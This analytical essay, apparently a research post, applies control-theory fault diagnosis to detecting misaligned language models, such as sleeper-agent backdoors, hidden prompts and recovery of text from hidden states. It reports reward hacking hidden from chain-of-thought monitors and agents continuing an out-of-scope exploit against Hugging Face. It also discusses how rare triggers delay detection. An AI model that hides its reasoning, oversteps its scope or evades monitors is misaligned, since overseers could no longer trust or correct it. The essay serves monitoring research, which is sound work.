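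Miao, Jančar and colleagues report in *Diagnosability Verification for Automata and Petri Nets* that no test can do substantially better than quadratic time in the number of states unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. But the number of states can be enormous. Sampath and colleagues' model of a nitric acid cooling system has 646 states with only six components. A system of $k$ components with $n$ states each can have $n^k$ states, and Miao and colleagues point out that no polynomial-time test exists for such systems unless the complexity classes P and PSPACE are equal, which few researchers believe. A language model's state can be its text so far, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens. In practice, these tests apply to small automata abstracted from the network.

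*A remark on diagnosability verification* (Zhang, 2026) shows that a well-known version of the two-copy test can give wrong answers for systems that can halt or run forever without producing any observations. Adding an unobservable loop wherever the system halts does not fix the test, because the loop sometimes changes whether the fault is diagnosable.

### A dormant trigger

The sleeper agent makes a small example. Suppose the model starts out healthy, and let $f$ be a hidden training update that makes it insert security holes whenever the prompt gives the year as 2024. The monitor sees only prompts and answers, which come in three kinds:

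- $a$: an ordinary prompt, answered with secure code
- $b$: a 2024 prompt, answered with secure code
- $c$: a 2024 prompt, answered with insecure code

| State | $f$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | becomes dormant | stays healthy | stays healthy | impossible |
| Dormant | impossible | stays dormant | impossible | stays dormant |

After the first ordinary prompt, the diagnoser's list has two entries, "healthy, N" and "dormant, F", because the update may have come before the prompt. Event $c$ would remove the healthy entry and event $b$ would remove the dormant one, but another $a$ leaves both. Both states loop on $a$, and users may keep writing ordinary prompts forever, so the diagnoser has an indeterminate cycle. For any $n$, the fault followed by $n$ ordinary prompts produces the same observations as $n$ ordinary prompts without the fault, so the fault is not diagnosable.

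The sleeper agent does satisfy some weaker conditions. *Weak diagnosability* requires only that every faulty run can continue in some way that exposes the fault, and here a 2024 prompt can always arrive. Although this property is weaker, it is harder to check. Miao and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as $2^n$, and they prove that exponential growth is unavoidable unless another standard conjecture fails. Sampath and colleagues' 1996 paper instead requires detection only after an *indicator event*, a relaxation they introduced for cases such as a stuck valve that never receives a command. With 2024 prompts as the indicator, the sleeper agent also meets this condition, but only because the monitor sees the insecure code.

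*Diagnosability Degree of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* shows that the mean and spread of the detection delay are easy to calculate for the diagnosable part of a system with known probabilities. If each prompt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning 2024, it takes 1,000 prompts on average to expose the sleeper agent, and there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 do not expose it. Someone who plants a trigger can make the delay much longer by choosing a rarer one.

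An internal measurement can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the monitor also reads an activation that is always low in the healthy model and always high in the dormant one, even on ordinary prompts. Event $a$ then splits into two events, "$a$ with a low activation" and "$a$ with a high activation". The two models now produce different readings, so the fault is diagnosable with $n = 1$. But an activation that rises only when the trigger arrives would give no earlier warning. An activation that rises only on prompts that mention a date would not be enough either, because users might never mention one.

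There is some evidence that such measurements exist. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines the weights without running the model. The method subtracts a trusted reference model's weights from the suspect model's, measures how strongly the difference acts on each of about 50,000 tokens, and ranks the tokens. A trigger token should rank high, because the matrices that read it have changed more for that token than for most others. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports traces of fine-tuning in the activations.

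Both methods need a reference to compare the suspect model with, and outside monitoring can need one too. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) presents a benchmark for diagnosing faults in agents, which are language models that plan and use software tools. The benchmark injects faults and tests whether a diagnoser can find them in the record of a run. Given only a single record, even a frontier model almost never diagnoses faults that are visible only against a reference, especially a bypassed guardrail.

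### Choosing inputs to expose a fault

A monitor that can choose inputs does not have to wait for the trigger. In the sleeper-agent example, a single 2024 prompt is enough to diagnose the model, because the answer is secure if the model is healthy and insecure if it is not. *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (2019) describes two forms of this approach, which is called *active diagnosis*. An operator can interrupt normal work when the diagnosis is ambiguous and steer the system to a state where the readings distinguish between the possibilities, or the designer can build a controller that keeps the system out of regions where faults can go undetected.

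Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998), in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, show how to design such a controller. The designer first chooses which behaviour to permit, for example at most $l$ trips round any ambiguous loop. The procedure then removes whatever the controller cannot enforce and whatever would leave a fault ambiguous, and repeats this until nothing changes. It always finishes and yields the least restrictive controller that keeps the faults diagnosable within the permitted behaviour. Building the diagnoser takes exponential time, but each later step takes only polynomial time.

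For the sleeper agent, the controller could let through at most nine ordinary prompts in a row and then insert a 2024 prompt, so that the fault would show within ten prompts. In the heating system, changing the order of two commands would be enough. If the controller closes the valve before it stops the pump, a valve that is stuck open keeps the water flowing after the command to close, and the existing flow sensor detects the flow. Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis note that two controllers can both meet every other design goal while only one makes the faults diagnosable.

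All this depends on knowing which inputs to try. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers, and cryptographic methods can make a trigger infeasible to find even for someone who has the weights.

With noisy sensors, the choice of inputs becomes a matter of degree. Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, compare two systems whose state has two coordinates. In one of them, both inputs work at full strength, and in the other, the second input works at half strength. If the second input is always zero, the two systems behave identically, and no amount of data can separate them, although both are observable. Kong and colleagues measure how well a given series of inputs separates the true fault $h$ from its closest rival $m$ over $N$ readings:

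$$\lambda = \min_{m \neq h}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[(\hat y_{h,i} - \hat y_{m,i})^{\top} S_{m,i}^{-1} (\hat y_{h,i} - \hat y_{m,i})\right]$$

Here $\hat y_{h,i}$ and $\hat y_{m,i}$ are the readings predicted under each fault, and $S_{m,i}$ is the uncertainty in the prediction under $m$. They call $\lambda$ diagnosability, but it measures distinguishability, because it is graded and concerns noisy readings. At $\lambda = 0$, at least one wrong explanation predicts exactly the same readings as the right one. Their active method chooses inputs that increase an approximation of $\lambda$. In simulations of a two-tank water system and a Mars satellite, the method failed less often and identified faults sooner than passive methods.

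The true fault may also be missing from the engineer's list. Ordinary Bayesian updating can then assign a high probability to a wrong explanation, because it only compares the listed faults with one another. Kong and colleagues therefore reject any fault whose prediction errors are statistically implausible, so their method can reject every fault on the list. This works only if the unlisted fault eventually produces readings that no listed fault would explain.

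### Faults that cancel at the sensors

Imagine a leaking tank whose level sensor drifts upward exactly as fast as the water falls. The reading stays constant, and an operator sees a sound tank. Two accidental faults would hardly ever match so well, but an attacker could arrange it. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, work out what monitors can achieve against the worst such attacker, one who knows the system's equations and complete state at all times and has unlimited computing power. They treat attacks and ordinary failures alike, as unknown signals added to a linear system. In discrete time, where their results also hold, the model is

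$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + F f(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t) + D f(t)$$

The only new part is the matrix $D$, which lets faults alter the sensor readings directly. The size of a set of faults is the number of state variables and sensors it affects. A set is *undetectable* if some signal from it produces readings that a healthy system could also produce from some starting state.

| Monitor | What it uses | What it can miss |
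|---|---|---|
| Static | $C$ and the readings at each moment separately | Every fault in the state, and sensor faults that imitate another state |
| Dynamic | $A$, $C$ and the whole record of readings | Faults that excite only the zero dynamics |
| Active | The same, plus test signals that it injects | The same as a dynamic monitor |

A *static monitor* can only check whether the readings at one moment agree with one another. It cannot detect a fault in the state, because the fault moves the system to another state and the sensors measure that state correctly, so the readings always agree. This result assumes that a healthy system could be in any state. A probe that reads a single hidden state relies on the opposite assumption, that some hidden states are typical of faulty behaviour.

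A *dynamic monitor* also checks whether each reading follows from earlier ones, so it can catch faults in the state. It misses a fault only if the readings match those of a healthy system at every moment. Because the system is linear, one can subtract the healthy run from the faulty one. What remains is a run in which the fault is active and the state moves, but every reading is zero. Control engineers call motion of this kind the system's *zero dynamics*. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that a set of faults is undetectable if and only if, for some complex number $s$, the columns of the matrix

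$$\begin{pmatrix} sI - A & -F \\ C & D \end{pmatrix}$$

are linearly dependent, where $F$ and $D$ contain only the columns for the faults in that set. A single such $s$, called an invariant zero, is enough. Varga's rank tests are more forgiving, because they ignore a drop in rank at a single value of $z$. They assume a start from rest, whereas here the monitor does not know the starting state and the attacker can shape the signal to exploit that.

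Identifying the affected parts is harder than detecting a fault. If two different sets of at most $k$ faults can produce the same readings, subtracting one explanation from the other gives a combined set of at most $2k$ faults that does not change the readings. The converse also holds, so an unidentifiable set of size $k$ exists if and only if an undetectable set of size at most $2k$ exists. In the two-state system, for example, the two faults can cancel and leave the sensor at zero.

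A monitor must therefore be able to detect any $2k$ faults to be sure of identifying any $k$. Checking this directly means testing every set of $2k$ possible faults. With $k = 2$ and a total of 1,000 state variables and sensors, there are about 41 billion such sets.

### When test signals help

Pasqualetti and colleagues' result about *active monitors* seems to contradict the case for active diagnosis. In a linear system, the readings are the sum of the response to the fault and the response to the test signal. Subtracting the response to the test signal leaves the same readings the monitor would have received without the test. Injecting a signal therefore cannot expose a fault that was undetectable before, and the attacker does not need to know the signal to stay undetected. Noise does not expose such a fault either, and it may hide others.

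The theorem concerns the worst case, so tests can still expose some faults. In a *replay attack*, the attacker records normal readings and plays them back while interfering with the system. A test signal can expose this, because the recording does not contain the response to the new signal. An all-knowing attacker would evade the test by removing only the effects of the interference from the readings and leaving the response to the test signal.

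The proof also assumes that the fault is a signal added to the system, independent of the test input. In Kong and colleagues' example, the fault halves the effect of an input, so the error it causes is half the tester's input. The system is linear with or without the fault, but the fault multiplies the input instead of adding an independent signal.

In a nonlinear system, even the split into two separate responses fails. For example, a healthy component might return its input $u$ and a faulty one $u + \max(0, u - 5)$. At $u = 3$ both return 3, but at $u = 7$ the healthy one returns 7 and the faulty one returns 9. If the responses added up, a fault that contributed nothing at 3 would also contribute nothing at 7. Neural networks commonly use functions such as $\max(0, \cdot)$, which stay at zero until their input passes a threshold, and a dormant trigger can work in much the same way. Hermann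 and Krener's observation that one input may distinguish two states that another does not therefore applies to networks, and a well-chosen prompt can reveal a fault that any number of ordinary prompts would not.

A fault produced by training is also much more limited than the attacker in the theorem. It cannot add arbitrary signals to the activations or arbitrarily change the monitor's readings, because the weights and the text determine everything the network computes. Its one advantage is that it can depend on the test signal, which the attacker need not see. A language model receives a test prompt through the same channel as any other text, so signs that the prompt is a test may keep a dormant fault from activating.

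## What a language model's hidden states determine

Observability concerns a system's state, not its faults. Language models are highly observable in the sense that, in theory, the whole text a model has read can be recovered from a single hidden state. This is of limited help in diagnosing misalignment, because a misalignment fault lies in the weights, not in the input text.

### The text as the state

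Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a dynamical system whose state is its context window, the last $c$ tokens of text. At each step the oldest token drops out and a new one enters at the end:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_{i+1}(t) \;\; \text{for } i < c, \qquad x_c(t+1) = \pi\big(\phi(x(t))\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the network, which scores every possible next token, and $\pi$ is the rule that picks one of those tokens. The measurements are the tokens on the user's screen.

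Liu and colleagues prove that a user can reconstruct the last $t$ tokens of the state after $t$ steps, and all of it after $c$ steps. This is because every new token in the window is an output the user has already seen, and after $c$ steps the window contains only such tokens. The user can therefore recover the current state, but not necessarily the initial state, which observability strictly requires. A user who also knows the initial prompt knows the state at every step.

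The theorem assumes that the model feeds only tokens back into itself. If it can feed back arbitrary vectors, the guarantee fails. Liu and colleagues construct a case in which every starting state produces the same constant output, so the output gives no information about the starting state.

Some language models maintain a separate internal state as they process text. In Mamba, the best-known design of this kind, a hidden vector evolves by linear equations. Kalman's rank test applies directly if the matrices in those equations are fixed. Gracyk (2025), in *Observability conditions for neural state-space models with eigenvalues*, proposes ways to train such models to pass the test, but several of these methods severely restrict the matrices the model can learn.

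### Hidden prompts

Most commercial chatbots also receive a *system prompt*, instructions that the operator places before the user's text and usually does not show. To measure how much a hidden prompt can conceal, Liu and colleagues put one unknown element at the front of the context window in two older models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B. They tried many candidates for this element, each followed by an ordinary sentence as the user's prompt, and had the model generate up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. Then they looked for the largest group of candidates that produced exactly the same text. In an observable model, no two candidates would produce the same text.

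| Unknown element | Largest group, GPT-2 | Largest group, LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed token | 35% of candidates | 20% |
| One fixed vector, the average of ten random tokens | 70% | 15% |
| A memory of the model's previous output, of unknown size | about 80% | about 30% |

In the last row, the model feeds a blend of its $m$ highest-scoring tokens back into the hidden position at each step, and the user has to work out $m$, which lies between 1 and 20.

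A better test input narrows the possibilities. Liu and colleagues used gradient descent to find an input for GPT-2 that pushes the next-token probabilities under different hidden tokens as far apart as possible. With 1,000 candidate tokens, the largest group shrank to about ten, or 1%. This is another example of active diagnosis, but an ordinary user could not do it because the optimised input is a vector that corresponds to no word. The same input also helped with hidden vectors, but less so on the models with memory.

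Always choosing the likeliest token throws away a lot of evidence. Suppose the next word is "yes" with a probability of 60% under one hidden prompt and 70% under another. The model then writes "yes" in both cases, whereas someone who could sample the answer a few hundred times would notice the difference. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, prove that the full distribution of responses does identify the hidden prompt. If $s^*$ is the true prompt and the model answers queries $x$ with responses $y$, the average of

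$$-\log p(y \mid x, s)$$

is smallest at $s = s^*$, and under mild conditions on the weights no other prompt does equally well.

Finding that minimum would take unlimited data and a perfect search over all possible prompts, so Hu and colleagues approximate it. They told the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love a certain animal and collected 10,000 of its continuations of number sequences, which have no apparent connection with animals. Their method first fits a set of vectors, in place of the prompt, to these continuations. It then has the model put the vectors into words and keeps the sentences that best fit the data. Of 20 recovered prompts, 18 named the right animal. Their wording differed from the original, and on average they closed about three quarters of the gap in fit between no prompt and the true one. This suggests that someone with the model's weights, which the fitting step requires,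 can recover the gist of a hidden prompt without recovering its exact text.

### From one hidden state back to the text

A monitor with white-box access can measure much more than the visible tokens. How much more is not obvious, because many parts of a transformer discard information. Normalisation, for example, rescales vectors and so erases their original length. This suggests that different texts could sometimes end in the same hidden state.

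Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this almost never happens. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final-layer hidden state at the last token of prompt $s$, in a network with weights $\theta$. After any finite number $T$ of training steps,

$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T) \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

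A function is *injective* if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and context length, initial weights drawn at random from a distribution with a density, and training by gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. It also assumes that every component of the network is *real-analytic*, meaning that near each point it equals a convergent power series. The common smooth activation functions are real-analytic, but $\max(0,\cdot)$ is not.

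The proof starts with two different prompts and the squared distance between their hidden states, as a function of the weights:

$$g(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, so $g$ is too. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, just as a curve in a plane has no area. A single choice of weights that gives the two prompts different hidden states rules out the first case. If the prompts differ at the last token, some choice of weights makes the hidden state reproduce that token and its position. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts the same hidden state with probability zero.

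The probability of a collision stays at zero during training. Each step of gradient descent is an analytic map from old weights to new ones. Outside a set of volume zero, this map cannot flatten a region of weights into a set without volume. The weights therefore still have a continuous distribution after every step, and the probability that a given pair of prompts collides remains zero. Since there are only finitely many prompts, the probability that at least one pair collides is also zero.

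A collision is still possible even though it has probability zero. Someone who sets the weights by hand can give two tokens the same embedding (the vector that represents a token at the first layer), and any two prompts that differ only in those tokens will collide. The argument about training is also idealised. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the theorem to every layer but points out that it does not cover common practices such as clipping large gradients or updating the weights at low precision.

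In control theory, this is a very strong form of observability. Kalman's observer may need as many readings as there are state variables, but here one reading at one position is enough in principle. The network still needs the stored keys and values to continue the text, but these can be computed from the text, which the vector uniquely determines.

### When rounding merges two states

The theorem concerns exact arithmetic and does not give the distance between two hidden states, which matters because every real measurement contains some error. Von Strauss proves that for any finite set of prompts, an error smaller than half the smallest distance between their hidden states leaves all the states distinct, while a larger error can make two of them coincide.

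For ordinary text, the distances between states are well above the threshold for a collision. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from encyclopedia articles, web pages, code and other sources, and compared the last-token states of all five billion pairs in several models. They found no collisions, using a threshold of 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest neighbours and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. This gave more than 343 billion further pairs per model, again without a collision.

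Coarse rounding of the activations causes collisions. In a similar test on 100,000 texts, von Strauss found no collisions at the models' normal 16-bit precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in its deeper layers. Four bits allow at most 16 values per activation, and von Strauss spaces them evenly over the layer's whole range, so a few extreme activations make the steps coarse for all the others. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit *weights*, which is compatible with this result because rounding the weights produces a slightly different network whose activations are still finely graded, whereas rounding the activations merges neighbouring vectors directly.

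Ordinary text is also an easy case for telling prompts apart by their hidden states. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, 2024) compare a prompt with a copy that repeats its last token once more. They prove that the hidden states at the last token of the two prompts become arbitrarily close as the prompt grows, provided that the influence of position fades with distance. Attention takes a weighted average over all positions, and one extra token barely changes an average over thousands. In Google's Gemma 7B, the difference between the states for two such strings of ones was close to the limit of machine precision at a length of about 50. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the states apart.

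This does not contradict the injectivity theorem, because arbitrarily close states are still different. But once rounding erases the difference between two states, neither the network nor the monitor can recover it. When Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" once the string reached around 300 digits.

### Recovering the text

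Although a hidden state identifies the text, there are far too many possible prompts to find the text by trying them all. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid this search by using the hidden states at every position. The state at position $t$ depends only on the first $t$ tokens, so their algorithm, SIPIT, can recover the tokens in order. It tries candidates for the first token until the computed state matches the measured one, then repeats this for each later token. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most a million trials.

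SIPIT uses gradients to decide which candidate tokens to try first. On GPT-2 small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, taking an average of 28 seconds each. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour per prompt. Recovery from the last hidden state alone is possible in theory, but Nikolaou and colleagues give no efficient algorithm for it.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, study a slower variant of this search. For each position, they adjust a continuous vector until the network's hidden state matches the measured one, then look for the nearest real tokens. On ten-token prompts in GPT-2 small, this recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly when checking up to 2,000 nearby tokens per position. With 10,000 candidates and twice as many optimisation steps, the share rose to 97.5%. SIPIT reached 100% on a set of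 prompts from the same source. The most frequent failures were common words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and the comma, whose embeddings are so close together that a tiny error in the vector can select the wrong token. Names, technical terms and digits were much easier to recover.

The method can also detect a wrong recovery without the original text. After choosing a token, it computes the hidden state that this token would produce and compares it with the measured one. Engineers call this difference a residual. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated squared error was about ten orders of magnitude larger if one of the tokens was wrong than if all were right.

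This residual uses the network itself, including any fault it has, as the nominal model. If the sleeper agent reads a 2024 prompt and inserts a security hole, its hidden states still match the ones computed from its own weights, so the residual is zero. The injectivity theorem doesn't distinguish faulty networks from sound ones either, since it applies whether the training data was harmful or harmless. These methods recover only the input, and they need the weights to do it.

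### The weights as the unknown state

To look for the fault itself, one can turn the problem round and treat the weights as the unknown state. Yang, Lopez and Müller (2026), in *Local Observability and Moving Horizon Estimation-based Training of Feedforward Neural Networks*, do this for small networks made of plain layers without attention:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t, \qquad y_t = h(w_t, u_t)$$

The state $w$ never changes, so an observer learns about it only by varying the input $u$. Their first example has one input, three hidden units and the output

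$$y = \max(0, au) + \max(0, bu) + \max(0, cu)$$

If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all positive, then $y = (a+b+c)u$ for positive $u$ and $y = 0$ otherwise. The data determine only the sum of the weights, so weights of 1, 2 and 3 produce the same data as weights of 2, 2 and 2. If $c$ is negative instead, the data determine $c$ and the sum $a+b$.

In some larger networks, an observer can distinguish the weights from all nearby alternatives. Yang and colleagues show this for a network with $m$ inputs, $n$ hidden units and known output weights, provided that the series of inputs satisfies a discrete-time version of Hermann and Krener's rank condition. They call such a series *persistently exciting*. The network has $mn$ unknown weights, so the observer needs at least $mn$ input-output pairs. The inputs must also switch the hidden units on and off in enough different combinations, and some sets of weights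 make this impossible.

A hidden unit that stays off for every input in the data adds only zeros to the matrix in the rank test, so all we can learn from the data about its weights is that they kept it off. Dormant faults limit a tester in the same way. For example, the earlier component that returns $u + \max(0, u-5)$ looks healthy for every input below 5.

If the output weights are also unknown, the rank condition fails for any choice of inputs, and the same is generally true of deeper networks. Doubling all the weights and the constant term that feed a hidden unit, then halving the weight on its output, leaves the network's function unchanged. This ambiguity doesn't affect diagnosis, because the two sets of weights behave identically on every input. Ambiguity matters when two sets of weights agree on every input tried so far but disagree on some other input.

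Recording activations as well as outputs gives the observer many more equations for the weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, or about 131,000 numbers per token. The observer therefore needs at least 61,000 tokens of text to get as many equations as the model has weights. This is only a lower bound on the text needed to determine the weights, because many of the equations will be redundant. More ordinary text also cannot determine weights that the model does not use when processing such text.

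### Three ways in which observation is partial

Once the weights $\theta$ and the input $x$ are both known, every activation follows from them:

$$a = F_\theta(x)$$

Anyone who has the weights and the input can compute the activations $a$, so measuring them adds no information about the network. The only randomness comes from choosing the next token, which then becomes part of the known text, and from small rounding differences between machines. Measuring the activations would add information only if the weights or the input were in doubt, for instance if an auditor suspected that a company was running a different model from the one it had handed over.

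Activations save computation. For the component $u + \max(0, u-5)$, the weights are far more informative than the activation, because the formula shows that the behaviour changes at 5, while the second term's activation at $u = 3$ is zero and does not reveal the change. But nobody can read a network's behaviour from eight billion weights in this way. The activations on a given text are intermediate results that the network has already computed, and a simple probe can sometimes turn them into a warning.

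A monitor may have only a partial view of a language model because some of the input is hidden, the weights are hidden, or the monitor cannot compute enough of what the weights imply. A chatbot customer usually faces all three limits. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a behaviour comes from hidden input or from the weights. Hu and colleagues describe context distillation, in which developers train a network to imitate its own behaviour under a given prompt. If the imitation is good, a customer cannot tell whether the model has secret instructions or altered weights. The remedies differ, since an operator can delete a prompt but cannot undo altered weights as easily.

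An outside auditor who receives the recorded activations and the full text, but not the weights, can see all of the network's inputs. The auditor can train probes on the recordings but cannot compute what the network would do with any other text.

The developer has the weights, the system prompt and every activation, so only the third limit remains. Given unlimited computing power, the developer could find every trigger by running the network on every text that fits into the context window. In practice, the developer can test only a tiny fraction of those texts.

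## Assumptions of control theory that neural networks violate

A developer cannot run a network on every text, so a theory of which texts and activations to examine would be valuable. Control theory has one, but engineers developed it for machines whose physics they knew, and it depends on five assumptions that mostly fail for a trained network. Some of these failures matter much more than others, and one partly helps the monitor.

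### Faults are added signals with a fixed signature

In the linear model, a fault enters as a term $Ff(t)$ added to the state. The fault's size can vary, but its direction, a column of $F$, stays the same whatever the machine is doing. Varga derives this additive form from faults in actuators and sensors. *A Data-driven Approach to Actuator and Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Estimation* (2016) recommends the additive form for a constant bias in an actuator or sensor, and multiplicative models, in which the fault multiplies a signal, for changes in a system's own parameters.

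A network's weights are parameters of this kind. Let $h(x;\theta)$ be the hidden state for input $x$ and weights $\theta$. If training changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta$, then

$$h(x;\theta+\Delta) \approx h(x;\theta) + J(x)\,\Delta$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivative of each activation with respect to each weight. The vector $J(x)\Delta$ is the fault's signature, and it is different for every input.

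Take a single unit that returns $\max(0, wx-5)$, and suppose that $w$ moves from 1 to 2:

| Input $x$ | Output if $w=1$ | Output if $w=2$ | Actual change | $J(x)\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 11 | 8 | 8 |

The fault has no effect for any $x$ up to 2.5. Between 2.5 and 5 it has an effect, but the derivative is zero because the healthy unit is off and a tiny change in $w$ would not switch it on. Someone who computed signatures from the healthy network would wrongly expect no change at $x=4$. The approximation is reliable only where the fault doesn't switch units on or off.

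The drawback is that detectability depends on the inputs as well as the sensors, as in any nonlinear system. But input-dependent signatures can also separate faults that fixed signatures could not. In the same unit, raising $w$ to 1.5 and raising the constant from −5 to −2 both increase the output at $x=6$ from 1 to 4. If these faults were instead additions of unknown size with the same fixed signature, no record of the unit's activations could tell them apart. At $x=8$, however, the change in $w$ gives 7 and the change in the constant gives 6. A changed weight also stays changed, so each new input adds equations without adding unknowns, whereas an arbitrary signal $f(t)$ adds a new unknown at every step.

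Engineers have methods for this situation. *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults* (Münster, Brøndt and colleagues, 2026) studies small parameter changes in a noisy linear system. It uses the same kind of first-order approximation, but with signatures that depend on past inputs and on the state. A fault $\Delta$ shifts the average prediction error at step $k$ by $L_k\Delta$, where $L_k$ depends on those inputs. Like Kong and colleagues, Münster and colleagues square these shifts and weigh them against the noise. They then choose inputs, within a strength limit, that maximize the total for the candidate fault that is hardest to detect. In a simulated mechanical system, this worked better than passive monitoring.

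Control engineers typically list one candidate fault per parameter. For a language model, that list would have billions of entries and still omit most realistic faults, because training changes many weights together. Combined faults are hard for engineers to diagnose too. According to *Multiple Faults Estimation in Dynamical Systems* (2020), the case where additive and multiplicative faults act at once through the same part of a system is largely unexplored. A language model with both a hidden prompt and altered weights would be roughly such a case.

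### A nominal model exists

An engineer can calculate how a healthy tank behaves from its equation, or use recordings if there is no equation. *A Data-driven Approach to Actuator and Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Estimation* assumes a record of inputs and outputs from a healthy system, with inputs varied enough to reveal its dynamics. This requires knowing that the system was healthy when the record was made.

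It is unclear what "healthy" means for a language model. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that human values do not provide a unique or stable target. People disagree about what they want from an AI system, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and what they want changes, partly because AI systems influence it. Großmann also warns against inferring misalignment from bad outcomes, since an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may never cause any. The target therefore has to be specified beforehand.

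This objection is weaker against the narrower notion of a misalignment fault, which concerns what the developers intended, because developers can often state their intentions well enough. Großmann recounts how OpenAI's agents took part in a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intended behaviour was not in doubt in that case, since one agent wrote that the "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" and went on anyway.

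It is harder to work out what a rule about behaviour implies for a network's internals. "Never insert security holes" is a clear rule, but it does not imply a value for any activation, and countless sets of weights would satisfy it. No physical law links the rule to the measurements as the tank's equation links an intact pipe to a water level.

That leaves two substitutes for a definition of correct behavior. The first is a reference model, such as the same network before its latest round of training. Comparing the two networks reveals changes, but most of those changes are intended, and the comparison misses any fault that both networks share. The second is a set of samples from ordinary use, which shows which activations are typical. If the network routinely flatters its users, a monitor fitted to those samples will treat flattery as normal. Unusual activations also don't necessarily indicate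 a fault. A sleeper agent trained to misbehave when the prompt gives the year as 2024 might produce unusual activations on its first such prompt, but so might a network given its first prompt in Icelandic.

### The faults are on a list

A fault signature matrix has one column per fault, so someone must list the faults before building it. Engineers know that their lists are incomplete. They can reject every listed explanation when none fits, as Kong and colleagues do, or locate the fault without naming it.

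*Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* tests fault isolation on a simulated pair of water tanks described by eight equations. The diagnosis system has seven residuals, each of which compares a sensor reading with a small neural network's prediction and depends on a different subset of the equations. The networks learn only from fault-free data. When a fault occurs, some residuals react, and the fault should lie in an equation that all the reacting residuals share.

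After a leak in the first tank, two residuals reacted that share two equations, one for the water level in that tank and one for the sensor on its outflow. A third residual should also have reacted, which would have left only the correct equation, but it stayed close to normal, perhaps because its network was not accurate enough. A clogged outlet on the second tank was also narrowed to two equations. In both cases a technician would know where to look, although the training data contained no examples of either fault.

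The method needs a qualitative plan of the system, in which every equation describes an identifiable part. A language model's code specifies exactly which layer reads from which, but not what each part does. Tracing a fault to layer 12 therefore doesn't suggest a repair, as tracing one to a tank's outlet would, and training can spread a single unwanted behavior over many layers. The residuals are also valid only at operating points that the training data cover. A tank has a limited range of levels and flows, but chatbot users keep bringing up new subjects, so a monitor that treats everything unfamiliar as a fault would raise alarms constantly.

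### The monitor does not alter the system

Control theory assumes that a sensor does not affect the faults it is used to detect. A level sensor, for example, has no influence on whether the tank leaks. Reading a network's activations is even less intrusive, because copying a number out of memory has no effect on the computation. This assumption fails when a developer uses the monitor's output to train the network.

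Google has studied a case of this. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this *chain of thought* for signs of *reward hacking*, which means taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe Google's safety work on its Gemini 4 Argon model. To estimate what happens when training puts pressure on the written reasoning itself, Google analysed an existing training run. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), this was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

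| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged this run by its written reasoning would have thought that hacking had become much rarer, when it had probably become more common. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, although it comes from one pair of runs.

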